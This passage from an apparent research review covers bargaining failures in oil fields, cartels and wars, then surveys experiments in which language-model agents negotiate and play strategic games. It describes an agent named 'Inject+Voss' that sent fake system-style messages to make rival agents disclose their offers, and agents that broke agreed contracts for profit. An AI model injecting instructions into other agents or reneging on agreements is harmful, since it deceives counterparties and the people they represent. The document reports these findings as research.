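Libecap and Wiggins estimate that federal policy raised the unitized share by about 58 percentage points compared with Texas, after adjusting for field size and depletion. Majority voting alone can't explain this difference. On older federal fields, where drilling had begun before the firms negotiated, talks broke down in much the same way as in Texas and Oklahoma. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, was discovered in 1917 but not unitized until 1939.

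Firms that negotiated before drilling usually agreed within about six months. None of them knew where the oil was, so they could divide the revenue by acreage. This illustrates Forethought's point that some good deals depend on shared uncertainty.

Voting rules that let joint operations proceed without everyone's consent also helped. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 joint operations had gone ahead over objections. If unanimity had been required, some of the objectors might have signed rather than block the deal, but others would probably have used their veto to demand more. The firms that resisted unitization also lobbied against laws that would have made it easier, so agreeing on a better procedure was as hard as agreeing on the shares.

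Better geology would probably have settled the dispute over the Prentice field's rock. However, some of the evidence was in company records that rivals had reason to distrust, so augmented firms would also need a way to prove what their records contained. If better prediction let firms tell which leases were rich before anyone drilled, they would start arguing over shares earlier and could lose the period when agreement was easy. Even if everyone agreed on the value of its lease, a small firm could still hold out for a better price.

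The oil cases may overstate how much the firms lost by failing to agree. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that joint management isn't always better than competition, because the contracts leave some matters unsettled, which creates new problems. Some firms that refused to join may therefore have had good reasons. Trade journals also had less to write about when owners agreed quickly, although Libecap and Wiggins' production figures avoid this bias by covering whole states.

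### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing, for example by limiting what they produce. Courts don't enforce these agreements in countries that ban them, so members must keep to them voluntarily. Cartels provide evidence about how long self-interested parties can cooperate without binding contracts, though this cooperation harms their customers.

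A long-standing rule of thumb is that the average cartel lasts about five to eight years, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* reports that the modern international cartels in the sample from Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) took eight years on average to break up. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, that average would mean that about one in eight surviving cartels ended each year.

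Levenstein and Suslow separated cartels that antitrust enforcement ended from those that died "naturally", through cheating, quarrels or new competitors. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that the risk of a cartel ending rose significantly after 1995, when governments began to pursue international cartels more actively. Changes in how heavily individual firms discounted the future also affected how long cartels lasted. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more common when real interest rates were high. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which impatient players have less reason to protect future cooperation.

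Cartels that punished members for suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. This can still be consistent with the theory that retaliation supports cooperation, because in that theory the threat of retaliation deters cheating, and a cartel that works well rarely has to carry it out. Cartels that were already failing would also have had more cheating to punish, so the result doesn't establish that punishment made them collapse.

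Augmented firms in a cartel could watch one another more closely, which would make cheating harder to hide and false accusations less common. They would still attract new competitors if they kept prices high, and a competition authority with similar abilities might catch them sooner. If they could also make binding commitments that no court could undo, their cartels might last much longer than the historical average.

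That average covers only discovered cartels. Competition Policy International reports that, by most estimates, authorities uncover between 10 and 33% of cartels. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...?*, model how cartels form, end and are discovered to estimate how misleading this sample could be.

The average lifespan of discovered cartels could be misleading. Suppose half of all cartels last two years and half last ten, and each year of operation leaves a 5% chance that investigators will eventually find out. The true average is six years, but investigators would discover about 10% of the short-lived cartels and 40% of the long-lived ones, so the average among discovered cartels would be about 8.4 years. Discovered cartels could also be shorter-lived than average, if the most stable cartels are the best at hiding or if angry members of collapsing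 cartels go to the authorities.

### Evidence on the causes of war

Researchers can rarely observe what each side in a past war secretly knew, so they often look for indirect evidence in how wars unfold. If wars happened mainly because each side was unsure of the other's strength, fighting should soon reveal who was stronger and make a settlement possible. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this explanation fits long wars poorly. Powell also cited Britain's decision to stand up to Hitler in 1939. British leaders had been unsure whether limited concessions would satisfy him, and war became more likely as that uncertainty shrank, because they became willing to fight once they were confident that concessions would not work.

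Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) combines statistics on two centuries of wars between states with case studies. Weisiger found that leaders who went to war expecting an easy victory usually learned fairly quickly, and with relatively little destruction, that they were wrong. The most destructive wars tended to start when a state attacked because it feared decline, as in Fearon's model of shifting power. Such states often kept fighting for ambitious goals even when the war was going badly.

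Civil wars provide evidence about promises that nobody can enforce. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter reported that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. Rebels who lay down their weapons can no longer protect themselves if the government breaks its word. Walter found that negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms. This suggests that outside enforcement helps, though outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last.

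These studies suggest that commitment problems caused a large share of the longest and worst wars, while private information may matter more in shorter ones. Many wars involve both, which makes it hard to be more precise. In 1904, for instance, Japan had secret knowledge of its own strength and a reason to strike before Russia grew stronger in the region.

Better intelligence might therefore prevent, or at least shorten, many wars that begin with false optimism, but it would do less about the fear of decline. That fear could become more common if augmented agents improved quickly and unevenly. Outside enforcement would help only if someone was strong enough to provide it, and the strongest agents might have to build an enforcer together.

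All these comparisons begin with disputes that became wars. Rivals often settle a dispute before either mobilises, and a quiet agreement leaves far less evidence than a battle. If diplomats usually resolve uncertainty about strength but rarely solve commitment problems, uncertainty could be the more common obstacle in disputes yet the less common cause of long wars. A count of wars also can't show how often bargaining between states fails, because nobody has a full count of the disputes in which it succeeded.

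## Experiments with AI agents that bargain in pairs

Unlike people who study real disputes, researchers who run bargaining experiments with AI agents choose each agent's private information, so they can calculate exactly what the agents could have gained. They can also repeat a dispute thousands of times and assign a stronger or weaker agent to either side. Nearly all the agents in this research are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then converse and follow instructions.

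### Do more capable models waste less?

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on an order quantity and a total price. Expected demand is either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they don't agree.

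The size of the order determines the total profit, and the payment divides it between the buyer and the seller. If expected demand is 80, the best order is 80 units. These cost the seller $2,400 to make and bring the buyer about $4,560 on average, since demand sometimes falls short. That leaves about $2,160 to share, and any payment between $2,400 and $4,560 is better for both than no deal.

As in Rubinstein's model, waiting another round reduces what a deal is worth, and each agent knows how patient the other is. Liang and Xu compared the AI models with an equilibrium between fully rational agents. In that equilibrium, a buyer who goes first reveals its demand through its offer, and the seller accepts. A seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order. Agreement in this equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

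In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the attainable gains, not counting losses from delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average.

| | Flagship models | Middle tier | Weakest tier | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains captured, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
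| Gains captured after the cost of delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| Negotiations ending in a loss for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 0% |

More capable models therefore wasted less if delay was free, but at the cost of delay stated in the prompts, their longer negotiations cancelled the whole advantage. Liang and Xu treat the stated costs as a stress test, because a round between AI agents takes seconds and the real cost of waiting may be tiny.

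The weakest models often made basic mistakes. Every agent had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose it money, but more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a deal, usually because the buyer had overestimated what it would earn from the goods. The flagship models never made such deals when bargaining with copies of themselves. They seem to have used their extra rounds to find better terms. Sellers who went first typically proposed an order of about 60 units, midway between the two possible levels of demand, and the agents then bargained towards a better quantity.

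Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, both agents knew that some order would be profitable whatever the demand, so private information was not much of an obstacle. The experiment is good evidence that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how bargaining could still fail between agents that make no mistakes.

### Who gets the gains

Copies of the same model are equally able, but they rarely got equal shares when they bargained with each other. The buyer received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, the buyer received 91%. These differences persisted when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, so they don't come from persuasive language alone.

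The three flagship models also bargained with one another. The last column of the table is the average over the two roles.

| Model | Share of the gains as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the possible gains when it bargained with itself, slightly more than GPT-5.2, but it was by far the worst at keeping a share of them as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82 and 92% of the gains, while Qwen3-Max tended to respond to offers by asking for slightly more than its costs. A model's ability to create value was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would capture that value.

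Within one model family, the more capable model got more. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, it took 65% of the gains as a seller and 52% as a buyer. As a seller, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role. These mismatched pairs captured about as much of the total gains as evenly matched ones. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, also links longer bargaining with better terms. Doubao 2.0 Pro finished in about two rounds with a surplus score of 0.55, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

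The patience levels set in the prompts affected the split more than the choice of model did. In theory, the buyer should get about 13% of the gains when the seller is much more patient, and 91% when the buyer has the same advantage. In the experiments, the buyer got 40% and 71%. The more patient side got the larger share, as theory predicts, but the splits were much closer to equal than the equilibrium splits.

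Liang and Xu report that capability mainly affects how much value the agents create, while patience mainly affects how they divide it. Capability accounts for 66% of the variation in efficiency that their design explains, and patience for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the design explains only 7% of the total variation in efficiency and 15% of the total variation in shares, so a single negotiation could turn out very differently from the average.

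### Pleasant talks and poor deals

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports much less favorable results for the same kind of agent. In the study, 160 pairs of agents negotiated over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues, with five possible levels for each issue. Each agent had a private table of how many points each level was worth to it.

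The agents bargained over five issues. Two of these each mattered much more to a different agent, so the agents could help each other by giving way on the one they cared less about. On a third, both wanted the same thing, as an employer and a candidate might both want an early start date. Their interests were directly opposed on the fourth, and the fifth mattered little to either.

The agents agreed 96.2% of the time, after about six turns. But only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and in 76.6% of deals the agents missed the best result on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

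To measure how much the agents gained by talking, Li and colleagues compared the agents' deals with the average of all packages that both sides would have accepted. A package picked at random from this set loses 24.1% of the joint value on average. The negotiations therefore closed only about 15% of the gap between a random acceptable deal and the best one. On the shared interest, the agents did no better than chance.

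Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the value, compared with 21.6% for agents allowed to mislead. The difference could be due to chance, so lying was not the main problem. The agents were also poor at working out what their partners wanted. After the talks, a model reading the transcript from a negotiator's position could name the other side's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

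Li and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to a reader with its own stake and varied only that stake. The reader identified the negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 52% when they were reversed. It was partly assuming that others shared its priorities. This assumption hurts agents in bargaining, because they gain by trading concessions where their priorities differ. All the readings came from one model, however, so other models might be less prone to this error.

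### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap comes from how the studies measure success. A deal is either Pareto efficient or not, so one that misses the shared interest fails the test however good its other terms are. A fairer comparison, which still shows a substantial difference, is between the 95.4% of the gains that agents captured in the supply contract and the 79.5% of joint value they kept in the five-issue talks.

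The supply contract was also an easier problem. Only the size of the order affected the total, and a small error reduced it only slightly. If expected demand is 80 and the agents settle on 70 units, they still capture about 95% of the gains. They could divide these gains in money, so neither had to give up value to improve its share. The five-issue talks had 3,125 possible packages and no money, and the agents had to get several issues right together.

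The prompts also differed in how much they told the agents. Liang and Xu gave both agents the formulas for their profits, the costs and each other's patience, and hid only which of two levels of demand was the true one. Li and colleagues hid the partner's whole table of points. Another experiment gives reason to doubt that better information would have fixed the deals.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but informing both sides raised their combined score by only about 5%. When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The seller gave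 the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

The final deals depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what each term was worth to the agents. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. In version 2 of the example, where B has no use for more than 30 units, an agent like this seller might notice that B would be satisfied with 30 and still fail to claim the other 70.

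Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much because Li and colleagues don't name the two model families they used. In the supply contract, GPT-4o-mini captured only 85% of the gains, so weak models could lose a lot even on an easier problem. The car experiment was run with Qwen3-235B and repeated with DeepSeek-R1, neither of which was among the strongest models by the time the results appeared.

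Uncertainty about the future makes contracts harder still. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. The agents made workable contracts when prices and deliveries were predictable. In one setting where both varied a lot, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule for making gradual concessions did better. The agents rarely wrote clauses to cover spoiled or missing supplies unless the prompt suggested it.

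Most of these losses come from poor search and missed opportunities, so more capable agents should lose less. The results by tier in the supply contract support this, but that problem is the easiest of these. None of the harder experiments has yet shown how far losses fall as models improve.

### A week of trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings, whereas the bargainers in the experiments above had invented preferences. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then traded for them in an online marketplace without asking for approval. Each person had $100 to spend, and in the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

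Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market. In two of them, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Comparing the same items across versions, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are sizeable differences. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times.

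In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The stronger model may have found trades that would otherwise not have happened, or it may only have taken trades from people with Haiku. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stronger agents get a larger share of the gains from trade than that they miss fewer worthwhile trades.

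People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. A couple of dollars may also matter less to people than whether they got something they liked.

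People in the ultimatum game protect themselves by refusing unfair offers. This defense works for AI agents only if the agent or its owner can tell that an offer is unfair, and a less capable side may not be able to.

### Warmth, pressure and bargaining strength

If stronger models get better terms, could good instructions make up for a weaker model? In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over a rental contract, the terms of a job and the price of a chair. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote prompts, and their agents held 182,812 negotiations.

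*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the competition's main report, found that warm agents, which were friendly and empathetic, tended to do better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It struggled to gain much because other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it learned to get as much value as possible.

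Warm agents may have had better prompts in other respects, since people chose what to write. It is also unclear how far the advantage of warmth would extend to strictly self-interested agents, which wouldn't abandon a profitable deal just because the other side was rude. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may have to put up with bad treatment (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

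Some tactics worked only because the opponents were language models. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking its opponent to list its offers from first to best and final. It promised that its own side wouldn't see the answer. Many opponents complied, and Inject+Voss was very good at claiming value. Earlier proposals for conditional disclosure assumed that agents control when they reveal their secrets, but the opponents that complied did not. A more capable agent might find subtler ways to extract a rival's limits.

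Prompts had much less effect in Project Deal. Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but Anthropic found no significant effect on how often items sold, or on sale prices after adjusting for the asking prices people chose. Those instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas the competitors had tested and refined their prompts.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise their own bargaining strength. A buyer who could pay up to $235,000 negotiated the price of a house with a seller who would accept $225,000. In six versions, the prompts described one or both sides as strong or weak. For example, a strong seller had many interested buyers and no need to hurry, and a weak buyer had young children and no other house in view.

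These descriptions had little effect on the prices the models agreed on. With full details of the house, pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum, even when the seller was strong. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano agents typically settled at $235,000, the buyer's maximum, even when the buyer was strong or the seller was weak. In a version that gave neither side an advantage, human pairs usually settled at $230,000.

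This is weaker evidence against capable agents than it first appears, because Shah and colleagues tested only four small OpenAI models and changed the story without changing either side's price limit. A negotiator that considered only the numbers would have faced the same problem every time. The models in the supply contract did respond when the prompts stated the advantage as a number, though less than they should have in theory.

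### Agents trained to agree

These agents bargain because someone has told them to, and their training may make them too eager to settle, since developers usually train language models to be helpful and polite. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents bargained over supplies much as people do but were more willing to close a deal. Agreement rates of 96 to 99% may reflect this eagerness as much as skill.

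In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an AI buyer that had been opening with offers close to the most it could pay. They rewarded it according to how much it saved, with no reward for a failed negotiation and a penalty for exceeding its budget, and it stopped making such high opening offers.

The buyer soon learned to make very low offers. For a while this led to deadlock, because the seller refused the offers and the buyer could not defend them well. With more training, the buyer learned to concede when necessary and to argue persuasively. It eventually captured more of the gains than models over ten times its size, so the ability to capture gains can come from bargaining practice as well as from general ability.

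Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer, against a seller that didn't learn. If both had learned to hold out, they might have stayed deadlocked. The experiment suggests that a selfish bargainer can learn to avoid waste when its partner doesn't learn, but it leaves open whether two selfish bargainers would avoid it if both were learning.

The supply contract results give some reason to expect that agents of equal and high ability would waste little when they can pay each other and both would gain from any sensible deal. They give no reason to expect an equal split, since even identical copies divided the gains very unevenly. Strictly self-interested agents would also have a motive to correct any habit that cost them money, such as Qwen3-Max's soft bargaining as a seller. Where the models stayed close to an equal split despite a large difference in patience, such agents might agree to splits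 much closer to the extremes that theory predicts.

When the agents were unequal, the stronger one got better terms but far from all of the gains. GPT-5-mini received 35% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller against GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 would have gained nothing if the talks failed, and it couldn't take the goods by force, as A might in version 1. The experiment therefore can't show how a weaker agent would fare against one with a profitable alternative to agreement.

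Agreeable negotiators can also break their word. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment, agents agreed on a catering contract and then broke it with a cooperative partner in 16 to 90% of cases, depending on the setting. They did this for extra profit, even when the contract was easy to keep. Telling them not to, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but they earned considerably less. Asking an agent to keep its contracts would not restrain it if it cared only about its own profit.

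## Experiments with AI agents in dilemmas, coordination games and coalitions

In most negotiation experiments, AI agents could discuss terms, and any deal they reached took effect automatically. Other experiments remove these aids, so agents may be tempted to defect, have to guess each other's choice without talking, or be free to leave one group for another. If ability were enough to produce cooperation, more capable models should do better in all three situations.

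### Temptation to defect

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest test, in which 25 language models from seven developers played 38 classic games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a public good. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The players knew there would be ten rounds.

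The models differed little in how well they coordinated or reasoned several steps ahead. The typical spread between models was 6% of the average score for coordination and 11% for reasoning ahead. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

Models with similar strategic scores cooperated at different rates, which is good evidence that something other than strategic ability strongly affects cooperation. Because the scores were so close together, the study can't show how a much larger rise in ability would affect cooperation.

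Affonso reports that a model's developer explained more of the differences in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso based this conclusion on a comparison of averages, not a formal test. Cooperation rates also varied widely within companies, from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, differences between the three companies account for only about 36% of the variance in the published rates.

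Newer models did not consistently cooperate more. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Extended reasoning made little difference in two of the three available comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it.

The difference between larger and smaller models is the most likely sign of a link between ability and cooperation. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. But the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and faced each strategy only once per game. The small models also played against one another, so part of the gap could come from their partners. It is fairer to compare how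 often each model cooperated right after its partner did. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 93% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

The last round separates models that look similar on average:

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
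| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so a strictly self-interested player should defect then. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, the best strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and always defecting earns only 14. With that partner, Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is close to the best self-interested play. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate would be a mistake that loses it many points, and Claude Opus 4.6 would give up 2 points whenever it cooperated to the end.

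A high cooperation rate also doesn't imply efficient bargaining. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money, about as much as people do. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41 tokens. Two such players would always get what they asked for, but they would leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the ultimatum game and demanded more in the Nash demand game. Across the models that played one another, how much a model demanded was unrelated to how often it cooperated.

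### The same game in different units

If the payoffs in a game are utilities, multiplying them all by ten only changes the units. Ideal agents would play the same way, just as scale-invariant bargaining rules would select the same outcome. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether scaling affected how five models played a prisoner's dilemma, each against itself. The payoffs were penalties to minimise. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied all four numbers by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 ten-round games.

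Every model's cooperation rate changed with the factor:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The spread in Grok's cooperation is almost as wide as the gap between the most and least cooperative models in Affonso's study. Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, whereas Qwen3 cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew.

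An agent could have a consistent reason to respond to the stakes if it cared about something besides the penalties. Suppose an agent dislikes betraying a partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 5. At the original scale, betraying a cooperative partner saves it 2 in that round, so it cooperates. At ten times the scale, betrayal saves it 20, so it defects if it considers only that round. Cooperation would then fall as the stakes rise, the opposite of what Grok did.

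Han and colleagues also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative, but Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more as "selfish" agents at every scale. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the models understood the game, so some may have confused the two options. Either way, telling a language model that it is selfish is not a reliable way to find out what a self-interested agent would do.

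### Guessing what another agent will choose

Two agents that can't talk may still coordinate if one option, called a focal point, stands out to both. For example, two people who win only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100. Focal points matter in bargaining because a game may have many equilibria.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human level.

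More reasoning did not help and sometimes worsened the results. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so another player might have seen a different option first. A player can't deduce a focal point from the payoffs alone, because the payoffs are the same for every matching pair.

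Aharon and colleagues also used a game called the bargaining table, in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players see a board with several disks, each worth some points. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to either themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Every division on which they agree is an equilibrium, so a board with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria.

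The researchers matched a smaller and a larger version of GPT-oss with choices that people had made in an earlier experiment:

| | Model's average payoff | Human's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (20B) | 28.47 | 18.81 | 47.28 |
| Larger model (120B) | 28.53 | 32.03 | 60.56 |

The larger model wasted less because it avoided fights over disks, but almost all of the improvement went to the human. A strictly self-interested agent would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer the larger model as its representative. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its average payoff to 27.32. The amount of reasoning again had little effect, with total payoffs, averaged over both model sizes, between about 53 and 55 at all three reasoning levels.

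This supports a link between size and efficiency, but only for one pair of models. The human choices were also already fixed, whereas two augmented agents would each be trying to predict the other. They might do this very well, or they might find different options obvious because they had little culture in common. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, which suggests that similarity, as well as ability, helps.

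### Forming groups

Three or more agents must also settle who works with whom. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. In the main comparison, the six agents were two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their group or move, and at most one moved. A trial ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

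| How agents chose | Trials that ended in a stable grouping |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Asking the model directly | 41.8% |
| Joining whichever group paid most per member at that moment | 52.1% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Five guided steps comparing skills, value and costs | 73.2% |

Better-organised reasoning was therefore associated with more stability. But the study counted a grouping as stable if no single agent wanted to move. Two agents might still have gained by leaving together, which would put the result outside the core. The study also fixed how members shared a group's value, so an agent couldn't attract another by offering a larger share.

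The stability test relied on the agents' stated preferences. Guo and colleagues found that stability rose with consistency, or how often an agent gave the same answer when asked again. Consistency was 0.64 with direct questions and 0.86 with the five guided steps. An agent that consistently preferred a bad group would still help make the grouping stable.

Under the study's formula for a group's value and its published skill scores, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while no group of two or more can give its members more than about 0.2 each. Agents that understood these payoffs and wanted to maximise their own would all have worked alone. The stability rates are therefore evidence of how steadily the models answered, but little evidence of whether capable agents would form groups that served their interests.

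### Learning to make binding promises

The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) were programs much simpler than language models, which learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself. All the agents then saw the proposals and decided whether to commit to them. If everyone committed, the environment made them all do what they had proposed. Otherwise, each acted freely.

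In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and to commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, their chance of cooperating fell to zero. They also learned to reject a deal in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Agents that learned independently, without the commitment device, ended up defecting on each other.

In a harder game, no single-round bargain benefited both players. One player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got nothing. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each averaged 0.5 per round.

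Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments make cooperation an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues add evidence that selfish learners can find this equilibrium, even though mutual defection remains one too. Their method lets agents take into account how a proposal will influence others' decisions to commit. In one version, training also penalises proposals that would leave any player worse off than no deal. In that version, up to ten agents sharing the cost of a public good agreed more than 99% of the time. However, a strictly self-interested agent would not be trained to have this concern for others.

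The device also removes two of the main obstacles to agreement. It enforces every promise, and it binds the agents only when all of them agree, so two agents can't sign a separate deal that excludes a third.

These learners are far less capable than language models, but their goals are closer to those of self-interested agents. They cooperated when a binding deal meant that cooperating benefited them, and defected when it didn't. Language models instead have habits from human writing and from their developers' training. An agent that acted only on its own goals would keep such a habit only if it served those goals, for instance because others could detect the habit and rewarded it, as Gauthier hoped. An agent whose training had made fairness one of its goals would no longer be self-interested, however capable it became.

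Trained dispositions could still shape early bargains between AI systems, and those bargains may bind the systems' successors. The cooperation rates of today's models are therefore useful evidence about early bargains. But they are weak evidence about what augmented agents would do after working out which policies best served their goals. This is true of both GPT-5 Nano's constant defection and Claude's generosity.

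### Will models make rash commitments?

Hasty commitments could rule out safe Pareto improvements. In an example from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on half, and the other demands 80% and commits to setting off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree not to use such a device if the talks failed, unless an earlier commitment ruled out that agreement.

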